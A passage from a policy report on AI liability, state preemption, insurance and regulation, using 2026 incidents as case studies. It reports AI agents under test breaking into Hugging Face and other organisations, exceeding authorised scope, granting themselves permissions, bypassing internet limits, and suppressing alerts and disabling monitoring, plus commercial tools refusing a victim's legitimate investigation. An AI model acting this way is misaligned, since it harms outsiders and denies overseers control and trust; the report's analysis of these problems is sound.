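Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has worked with Democrats on two more bills. The AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with Dick Durbin in 2025, would let victims bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. He and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* says that developers could face civil and criminal liability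 under the bill if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Courts would need some way to decide which safeguards are reasonable, which would make technical standards more important.

### Floors, ceilings and state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal floor displaces weaker state rules but leaves stronger ones in place, while a ceiling displaces the stronger ones too. For example, if federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

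Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, first proposed something close to a federal ceiling. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have faced national rules modelled on the state laws, with fines of up to $1 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), they would also have had to hire independent auditors every six months, which is twice as often as in Illinois. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules.

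The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of changes that would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau, Frame and colleagues say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that she may go ahead without him.

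Even if federal law set only a floor, people could disagree about whether a state law met it. A state law might require better audits than the federal one but allow more time to report incidents, and someone would have to decide whether it was more protective overall.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would override some state laws in the same three areas. In June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the company wrote that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a judge that it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes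 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that only the Department of Commerce could ask a judge to block a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting this power, since Washington made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

The industry argues that one national rule would cost less than 50 different state ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on the association's own assumptions. Matt Schruers, its chief executive, makes a stronger point about direct conflicts, such as rules that require age checks while restricting the personal information needed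 to carry them out (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). New York and Illinois largely copied California's thresholds for frontier developers, so such conflicts are a weaker argument for overriding those states' frontier AI laws.

Opponents worry most that Congress will freeze rules and then fail to update them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He was one of 203 state lawmakers who warned in June that the industry would use the three-year freeze in court to attack other state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

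A case about airbags gives some support to that warning. Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda that had no driver's airbag, and sued the company over the design. Federal rules at the time let manufacturers choose among several kinds of crash protection. The law behind those rules said that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court nevertheless blocked her claim by five votes to four, because a duty to install airbags would have conflicted with the government's plan to phase in a mix of devices. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause to preserve generally applicable law, but a developer could still argue that a jury's demand for a particular safeguard conflicts with a federal policy of letting developers write their own frameworks.

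The administration has also tried to weaken state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some of them. EPIC argues that the commission has no such power. Political pressure may have been more effective. Fiefia's own bill, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports, passed a Utah House committee without dissent. After the White House called it "unfixable", the bill died in the state Senate.

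Any federal bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing new proposals. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, they will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so he may be more likely to sign a bill that helps victims sue than one that regulates what developers build.

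## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 as a test of the four mechanisms

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. These incidents resemble the accident in the lower right-hand cell of Trout's table, where a model still in testing commits major cybercrimes, though the known damage is far smaller. The agents were not working for a customer, so no customer could have pressed OpenAI to protect Hugging Face by paying for more care or switching to a competitor.

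### Who was harmed

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company also had to contain and investigate the attack, which lasted two and a half days.

Less is public about the other incidents. The table draws on Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

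| Developer | Who was affected | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Hugging Face | Access to five customer datasets |
| **OpenAI** | RubyGems, which distributes software packages | An attack in May |
| **OpenAI** | The Australian government | Unauthorised access to a healthcare database |
| **OpenAI** | The University of New Mexico | An attempt to hack its digital library |
| **Anthropic** | Three outside organisations | Break-ins during tests |
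| **Anthropic** | Police in Philadelphia | A false report about an unsolved murder |
| **Anthropic** | The state of Georgia | Access to vote count data without paying for it |

Google also disclosed unauthorised access during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

National Law Review describes another case, in which an AI system cancelled a stranger's reservation to help its user jump a waiting list. The user gained from this, so customer pressure could make such behaviour more common.

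### The victim that chose not to sue

Hugging Face had a better claim than most victims of a cyberattack, because OpenAI had admitted that its agents were responsible. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not want to sue. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that on 28 July Delangue instead asked OpenAI for a complete record of what the agents had done, and for $100 million worth of computing power to help researchers build better defences.

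Delangue told CNN that a company with about 200 employees had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers, according to iXBT's *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He also said that cyberattacks are crimes and that existing law should hold companies responsible for them. He described the talks with OpenAI as good but would not say whether it had accepted his proposal.

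His decision makes sense financially. Suppose the attack cost Hugging Face $2 million and a lawsuit would cost $3 million. Each side normally pays its own lawyers in American courts, so suing would leave Hugging Face $1 million worse off even if it recovered the full $2 million. California's anti-hacking law lets a judge award legal fees to a successful claimant, but Hugging Face would first have to pay those fees for years, and it might lose.

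Delangue had ruled out a lawsuit before Nvidia announced in September that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face. There is no evidence that the sale influenced him, although Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and so has its own reasons to avoid a legal fight with one.

A court would probably award far less than the $100 million for access to five datasets. But OpenAI was free to refuse, and Delangue had given up the threat of a lawsuit, which might have made it agree.

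### Lawsuits by people the agents did not hack

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the attack. As far as LASST knows, no AI agent has ever hacked it. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided it was important that "somebody do it" after Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

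LASST wants an order stopping OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. It is not asking for damages, which California's unfair competition law doesn't allow. To sue under that law, a private claimant must have lost money or property. LASST argues that it meets this requirement because it had to divert staff from other work to educate regulators and the public about the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' group, provided the group had not spent the resources on the lawsuit itself.

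LASST may have more trouble proving intent. The anti-hacking law it relies on prohibits intentional access, and OpenAI will presumably say that it never meant its agents to attack anyone. Constantin notes that another California law, AB 316, prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. But LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI acted intentionally.

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups filed a broader suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They argue that developers have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". A judge would find it much harder to turn that demand into a precise order than to ban unauthorised access. The complaint also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, which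 shows that a disclosure meant to protect a company from shareholder claims can help other claimants.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a suit on 16 November claiming that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. It is the strongest of the three suits because he does not have to show that the state lost money. According to Xinhua, the penalty of $2,500 per violation would apply separately to each of the two OpenAI entities he sued. Penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, or $5 billion if it counted misleading statements to a million customers.

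National Law Review cites polls in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% thought AI would have uncontrollable consequences. Those views could influence a jury in an injury case, but they matter less here because judges decide claims under California's unfair competition law.

A state may also hesitate to damage a major source of revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Bonta sued OpenAI even though this money had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

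### Insurers and buyers

The clearest reaction from insurers by October was a possible new exclusion. Hindustan Times reports that Verisk, which wrote the standard exclusions for generative AI, was considering optional exclusions for agentic AI. The broker Marsh called AI exclusions a "backward step" but accepted that insurers, brokers and clients would have to work together on new risks from autonomous systems. There is no good evidence yet that the break-ins changed the price of cover.

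Existing insurance policies may not clearly cover a break-in by an agent. National Law Review says that insurers could cite clauses that exclude "expected or intended" injury, although it argues that the usual rules of interpretation favour policyholders. Its readers are mostly businesses that might claim on such policies, and lawyers who represent those businesses would be likely to take that view. It also notes that one incident can involve a developer, a company that runs evaluations and a customer, so each may blame the others. An insurer that covered all three would have more reason to ask who was supervising the agent.

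Buyers gave developers little reason to change. Anthropic's number of large customers kept growing until at least the end of September, two months after it disclosed its first break-ins, though it might have grown faster without the break-ins. Investors were not obviously worried either. Anthropic told them that its models had been seen "granting themselves permissions they had not been given", and it still received orders for six times as many shares as it was selling, according to Bloomberg Law.

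Even a careful buyer would have had trouble preventing the attack on Hugging Face through a contract. Purchase contracts normally cover the product the buyer uses, but at least one of the models involved was experimental. A buyer could demand better security throughout development, but it would be paying to protect others from a model it might never use.

### Investigations and reporting duties

California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho. The European code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches might apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because OpenAI had already released it. But such reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

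OpenAI later asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. Engadget calls this a reversal because it says OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill before the legislature that year was SB 1047. The amendment would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the company may have commercial as well as safety reasons to support it.

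Investigators with older legal powers were more active:

- **Congress:** By mid-September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A few weeks later he and Chris Murphy announced their bill on agents that hack.
- **California:** Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. His office was also watching the rest of the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).
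- **Federal Trade Commission (FTC):** The commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October. They ran to more than 50 pages each and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack did not cause it. The commission can act against deception and against practices that cause substantial injury to consumers. Those powers may cover a false promise about safety or a leak of Hugging Face customers' data, but they apply less clearly to the hacking of a government database. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks.

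The California investigation uncovered incidents that OpenAI had not made public. OpenAI had disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the state has not published a full list. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered subpoenas mainly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

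### What the developers changed

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their practices well before any court could order them to. The August entries in the table draw on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change | What had just happened |
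|---|---|---|
| **July and August** | OpenAI restricts access to the research model involved, tightens limits on internet access and adds monitoring | OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own tests |
| **7 August** | OpenAI pauses internal work on GPT-6 Astra that does not meet stronger controls | It could not rule out that the model had reached its highest risk level for hacking |
| **18 August** | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | The same assessment, and continuing investigations of the attack |
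| **31 August** | Anthropic says it has halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | It had disclosed three break-ins a month earlier |
| **By 25 September** | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | A new incident on 20 September, and news that agents had probed US government websites |
| **28 September** | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had gone beyond its authorised scope in internal tests |

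OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said it would spend significantly more on detecting and stopping misaligned behaviour. It has since created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals, according to the Associated Press.

### Why the companies acted

Of the possible reasons for the August pauses, OpenAI's own safety policy has the clearest evidence. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release once a model reaches the "Critical" level. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, and it paused the work that did not meet its new controls. But OpenAI writes and interprets the framework itself, so it could have had other reasons for reading it cautiously that month.

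OpenAI also needed to protect its own systems. Bonta's complaint says that agents broke into OpenAI's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI would have wanted to fix that even if it did not care about outsiders. Nuclear operators have a similar reason to protect their reactors.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly shelved because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face* attributes the decision more generally to security concerns. A model that exceeds its instructions is dangerous to third parties, but it is also a bad product. A bank, for example, would not want an agent that moved money without permission. Customer pressure could therefore explain the decision to shelve the model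 better than it explains stronger controls on experiments.

Expected liability probably mattered less, at least for the incidents that had already happened. Hugging Face had ruled out suing by early August, and LASST did not sue until the day after news broke that OpenAI had shelved its model. OpenAI may have anticipated lawsuits, but the likely payments look small compared with the cost of waiting. In the earlier example of a model that earns $10 billion a year, a two-week delay costs about $385 million. If each incident counted as one violation, California's penalties would total about a thousandth of that. Fear of paying for a much worse accident could still justify a pause, as could a sincere wish to prevent one.

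Regulators could plausibly have influenced the September pause. The FTC, Hawley and Bonta were all investigating by then, but the subpoenas came later. No public document ties the pause to any of the three, and press accounts disagree about which incident prompted it. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) points to the incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to the earlier probing of government websites.

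Both companies were also planning to sell shares to the public. A pause might reassure investors who feared another scandal, but it could also worry those who wanted faster growth. Anthropic's halt came more than two months before its share sale, and that timing does little to show whether or how investors influenced the decision.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave reputation as a reason in September, when he said that the world "deserves confidence" that American companies will act responsibly. Employees may also have pressed for caution. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". These warnings show that some insiders wanted more caution, but there is no evidence in them that staff changed a particular decision.

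### Speed and traceability

The companies moved faster than the courts or regulators. OpenAI announced new precautions within weeks of the attack and a training pause after 38 days. The first lawsuit came 80 days after the attack began, the FTC's subpoenas after about three months and California's lawsuit after 128 days. A final judgment could take years. OpenAI announced its changes before the first lawsuit, so lawsuits could have influenced them only if the company expected to be sued.

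This speed depended on someone discovering who was responsible. According to Clubic's *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome*, the agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 21 July after searching its own logs. Hugging Face had noticed the harm by itself but needed the developer's records to trace the cause.

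Safeguards that protect outsiders from hackers can also hinder outsiders who are defending themselves, and those at other developers made Hugging Face's investigation harder. Jacobs reports that commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model, to review more than 17,000 actions.

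Other victims waited longer to learn of the attacks on them. The attack on RubyGems happened in May but came to light only after July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the break-ins by Anthropic's models dated back to April, and that Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July after OpenAI's announcement led it to check its own tests. Without the Hugging Face attack, these victims might never have learned what had happened.

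OpenAI acknowledged 80 incidents to California, and about a third of them (27) are public. If outsiders could trace only a third of the harm, the developer would pay for only that third even if every victim who could trace their harm sued and won. That would be too little to make the $5 million precaution from the earlier example worth buying. This is only an illustration, because many of the undisclosed incidents may not have harmed anyone outside the company.

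Developers also have a reason to disclose less. OpenAI published technical reports about the attack and then faced three lawsuits that drew on what it and others had disclosed. As in the Tumbler Ridge cases, a developer that looks for problems gives claimants more to use against it. Bonta's subpoena partly counters this incentive by forcing a company to answer questions, but he began investigating only because Hugging Face had noticed an attack.

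### Whether the changes worked

OpenAI's first round of precautions did not end the problem. The 20 September incident came after the August pause, and in early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Anthropic also dealt with the false murder tip and the Georgia incident in October. Some of these reports may reflect better monitoring or older behaviour, so they do not show that safety got worse, but they do mean that a pause or new controls are poor evidence of a safer system.

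The companies might respond differently to incidents that attract less attention. Delangue called the Hugging Face attack the first of its kind, and national newspapers covered it for months. A tenth or hundredth attack on a small company might not lead anyone to stop training. Many investigations, lawsuits and share sales also overlapped in 2026, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them. A better test would compare similar break-ins at developers facing different degrees of legal and public pressure.

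None of these incidents tested whether a developer or insurer could pay for a catastrophe. Hugging Face survived, kept its records and could ask OpenAI for help. Victims of a catastrophe might not be able to do any of this, and a pause afterward would come too late for them.

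## Which neglected safety problems these mechanisms can reach

The attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable victim, and OpenAI had logs that linked the attack to its agents. Many of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers would leave no such evidence. Whether lawsuits, insurance, purchase contracts or regulation can make a developer work on a particular danger depends largely on six questions.

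1. Is there an identifiable victim? A private lawsuit needs someone who has suffered a loss, and a liability insurer pays only if such a person has a claim. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt.
2. Can anyone trace the cause? If the victim cannot find out which model was involved, the developer pays nothing.
3. Can the responsible party pay, or can someone stop it? Damages deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. A ban on releasing a model works on a poor company as well as a rich one.
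4. Does harm appear before it is irreversible? Courts and insurers learn from small accidents, and a danger that gives no warning leaves them little to work with.
5. Can someone specify a precaution and check it? Regulators, buyers and underwriters usually need to name what they want. Strict liability leaves the choice to the developer.
6. Does the law reach the actor? The developer may be abroad, or a government may be running the system itself.

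In the table, "partly" means a mechanism can already influence developers in some cases. "After reform" means it could do so if a legislature, court or industry made the change named in the cell. "No" means the mechanism could not address the problem even with better rules. These ratings are judgements about the laws and markets of late 2026.

| Problem | Lawsuits | Insurance | Purchase contracts | Regulation |
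|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents that damage outsiders' systems** | Partly: victims can sue if they learn who did it | Partly: liability policies may pay, but exclusions are spreading | Partly: buyers want agents that stay within their instructions | Partly: older laws apply, but reporting duties miss many incidents |
| **Criminal use of models for cyberattacks** | After reform: a clear duty to protect strangers from users' crimes | After reform: insurers will care once developers are liable | No: the criminal is the customer | Partly: developers must assess the risk but mostly set their own limits |
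| **Biological weapons** | After reform: punitive damages, if a small attack comes first | After reform: compulsory cover for catastrophes | No: ordinary buyers gain little from the safeguard | Partly: some laws require assessments, but few set minimum safeguards |
| **Hidden misalignment and loss of control** | After reform: punitive damages, if there are near misses | After reform: a mutual insurer could require controls | Partly: buyers want obedient agents but cannot see hidden aims | Partly: developers must assess the risk, but no test is conclusive |
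| **Dangerous internal use before release** | Partly: only once an outsider is hurt | After reform: compulsory cover that starts during training | No: nobody has bought the model | Partly: California receives confidential summaries |
| **Openly released model weights** | After reform: liability for harm by modified versions | After reform: compulsory cover before release | No: users can download a model without a contract | After reform: safety conditions on release |
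| **One fault in many deployments** | Partly: there are many victims, but contracts cap damages | Partly: insurers fear these losses but may exclude them | Partly: a buyer can demand a backup | After reform: compulsory backups for essential services |
| **Concentration of power** | No: there is often no individual loss to compensate | No: there is no claim to insure | Partly: governments can divide work among suppliers | After reform: limits on who may control powerful systems |
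| **Basic alignment research that rivals can copy** | After reform: strict liability would reward some discoveries | After reform: a mutual could share the cost | No: a buyer pays for a product, not for its rivals' research | After reform: a levy could pay for research |

### Attacks by agents and by criminals

Most of the six questions have favorable answers for damage caused by agents. The victims are identifiable, the largest developers can pay for the damage from a break-in, and the harm so far has been repairable. Engineers know several useful precautions, such as cutting a test system off from the internet and limiting which passwords an agent can use. The main difficulty is tracing the damage to its source, since some victims learned what had happened only after a developer searched its own records.

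Trout and colleagues want a voluntary, anonymised database, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Every developer could learn about a flaw from an anonymous report, but a victim could not use it to identify whom to sue. Only the compulsory disclosures could provide that information.

Tracing harm to a model is harder when a criminal used the model to cause it. The victim of a ransomware attack may never find the attacker, let alone the chat logs that show which model the attacker used. Even with the logs, the victim would have to persuade a court that the developer had a duty to prevent a stranger's crime. Congress or a state could create that duty and require developers to keep records long enough to help investigators.

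The precaution is also difficult to specify. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic announced a model in April 2026 that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A defender who wants to repair those flaws makes many of the same requests as a criminal. If a developer must pay for the attacks its model assists but earns little from the attacks it prevents, the developer may refuse both users. Checking who the user is would be a better precaution than refusing everyone, and an insurer or regulator can verify that a developer does this.

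### Biological weapons

A biological attack could cost far more than any developer owns, so ordinary damages would not give developers enough reason to prevent one. Weil's proposal of punitive damages for near misses doesn't suit this risk well either. Suppose the police arrest a man who has used a chatbot to plan an attack but has not made anything. This is a clear near miss, but nobody can sue the developer because nobody has been injured. Weil's proposal would work only if a small attack came before a large one.

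Awards may also be too low when people die. American wrongful-death damages mostly reflect what relatives have lost and leave out much of what the life was worth to the person who died. Weil proposes changing the damages that courts can award for deaths, which would strengthen the incentive in every fatal case, but a foiled plot would still leave no one with a claim.

A regulator can act without a claimant. It can require a developer to test whether a model gives useful help with weapons, to filter dangerous answers and to restrict access for people it cannot identify. It can also regulate other companies, for example by requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Regulation suits this problem better than the other three mechanisms do, but the existing state laws let developers choose most of their own safeguards.

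### Hidden misalignment and use inside the company

A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. If it hides those aims until it has enough power to act on them, there may be no earlier accident to learn from. Nobody can yet specify a precaution that would reliably remove such aims. Weil writes that no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability would ensure the safety of arbitrarily capable systems.

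He takes this as a reason to prefer liability, since developers that expect to pay damages will look for solutions that no regulator could specify. But a developer that cannot tell whether its model is misaligned will also struggle to respond to liability. It can take real precautions by doing less with the model or by waiting, but it may not be able to get a solution however much it spends.

Courts, insurers and regulators can do more to limit what a misaligned model is able to do. A developer can restrict an agent's access to other systems, have a person approve important actions, and use a second model to monitor the first. An auditor can check all of these controls without knowing the model's goals. The controls would become less dependable as models got better at evading them, so courts, insurers and regulators can address this part of the problem mainly while the controls still work.

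Outsiders also may not know that a model used only internally exists. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to help train its successor, and the model passes on a hidden flaw. No third party has been hurt and no customer has bought anything, so lawsuits and purchase contracts can do little. An insurance requirement that begins at release would also come too late. Weil's full proposal would require cover for training as well as deployment, which would give an insurer a reason to inspect the model earlier. A legislature could also let a regulator test internal models itself instead of relying on the developer's summaries.

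### Openly released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. Neither an insurer demanding a new filter midway through a policy nor a court order can change the copies that strangers have already downloaded, so the developer has to take precautions before release. A law could set conditions for publishing weights, or make the developer liable for foreseeable harm caused by modified versions, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would.

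Neither reform would deal with a model published abroad. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible. He also notes that tort law and most kinds of regulation start to fail if governments nationalise AI as it becomes more powerful. A government might not allow lawsuits against itself or let its own regulator halt a military project.

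A strict condition on release would also hinder some safety work. After commercial tools refused to help, Hugging Face used an openly available Chinese model to investigate the attack on its systems.

### One fault in many places

Suppose every hospital in a city uses the same AI model to assign emergency beds. Each hospital may have chosen the most reliable model available. But if the model fails, it fails at every hospital at once, and patients cannot go to another hospital that is still working normally. Each hospital's choice therefore makes a failure worse for the other hospitals' patients, but no hospital takes this into account when it compares products.

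Insurers are unusually well placed to notice this, because one insurer may cover many of the hospitals. Trout and colleagues want insurers to track how much of their business depends on each model. An insurer could then charge a hospital less for keeping a backup from a different developer. The backup would help only if it didn't share the fault, and that may be hard to establish when developers train their models in similar ways.

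An insurer that excludes faults in the underlying model has little reason to require backups. A regulator could still require hospitals, banks and power companies to have them. This rule would be one of the easier ones to write, because officials can switch off the main system in a drill and check whether the backup works.

### Concentration of power

AI could let one company or a small group of officials gain power that nobody else can check. Trout cites Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who warned that a company with a decisive lead might turn economic dominance into political control and make "a world government dictatorship" possible.

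A company could make a government unable to function without it through largely lawful steps, such as winning one contract after another. No single contract would be an accident, and the process might injure no one in a way that a court could measure. Weil lists political disinformation and election interference among the harms that tort law cannot compensate. Higher damages or better insurance would not help with harms like these, because both depend on a legal claim and there is none.

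Governments can avoid depending on one supplier by buying from several, but the buyer may be the one gaining power. In the Pentagon dispute, the buyer wanted to remove a limit on mass surveillance that the seller wanted to keep.

Competition law, surveillance law and constitutional limits on officials are more relevant to concentration of power than most AI safety rules are. A regulator could still help by requiring developers to check that nobody has secretly trained a model to serve one person's interests. Reforms for other AI problems might make this one worse. For example, Weil suggests that antitrust exemptions could let developers agree to slow a dangerous race, but the same exemptions could help a few large companies keep out competitors.

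### Research that rivals can copy

Liability can lead to too little safety research even when developers pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose each of five developers expects to pay $30 million a year in damages, and a year-long, $40 million research project would find a way to halve that. Suppose also that the discovery is useful for only one year before models change. It would save each developer $15 million, or $75 million in total. But no developer would spend $40 million alone to save $15 million, especially if it could wait for a rival to publish the answer.

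If the five shared the cost, each would pay $8 million and save $15 million. Trout argues that compulsory insurance through a mutual could bring this about, because it would in effect force developers into a joint research venture. He expects it to help research on controlling untrustworthy agents, testing for dangerous capabilities, and possibly interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But he does not expect insurers to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their policyholders' existing products.

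Some researchers think safety will eventually require that kind of new design. Trout says public grants remain essential, and Weil also recommends prizes and direct government spending. In his full paper, Weil proposes putting part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. That money would arrive only after something had gone wrong, so it could not pay for the earliest research.

### When liability pays for invention

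Courts and insurers mostly spread precautions that already exist. In an American design-defect case, for example, the claimant often has to show that a safer alternative was available. Someone must first invent the alternative and measure how well it works.

Weil argues that strict liability gives developers a reason to do this themselves, while negligence does not. In the earlier example, a precaution costs $5 million a year and reduces strangers' losses from $20 million to $10 million. If nobody has invented it yet, a developer under negligence owes nothing for the $20 million, because it has not left out any reasonable precaution. If the developer discovers the precaution, a court will expect it to spend the $5 million, so the discovery leaves it worse off by that amount each year. Under strict liability for all the harm, the developer would spend the same $5 million but save $10 million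 in damages, leaving it $5 million a year better off.

Negligence liability can discourage a developer from looking for new precautions. The effect is weaker if the precaution would also improve the product, or if the developer expects someone else to find it soon.

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s to test whether liability encourages research. They estimated that liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15% at the average level of liability costs, but lowered it at very high levels. Most of the effect was on research into products rather than manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that firms were responding to lawsuits over design.

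Comparing firms in a single period cannot easily separate cause from effect. Viscusi wrote in a later Cato Institute article that industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs. Firms that do more research may therefore attract more lawsuits, which would produce the same pattern even if liability had no effect on research.

Changes in the law provide better evidence. Between 1985 and 2005, some American states capped patients' damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial losses. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) compared medical-device patents by inventors in states with and without caps, before and after the changes. The caps reduced patenting by about 14%, mostly after five years. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments showed no such fall, which makes a general decline in invention in those states a less likely explanation.

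Galasso and Luo's explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that reduce the risk of a bad outcome, and inventors respond to that demand. The fall was largest in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and was small and statistically insignificant in dentistry and optics. It was also concentrated among patents of middling quality, measured by how often later patents cited them. They found no significant effect for the most valuable fifth of patents, which is discouraging if AI safety depends on a few major breakthroughs.

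### When liability stops invention

Liability can also make suppliers leave a market. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a polymer and had much more money. Suppliers of polymers and silicone then began withdrawing from the whole implant market, because it brought them little revenue and a lot of legal risk.

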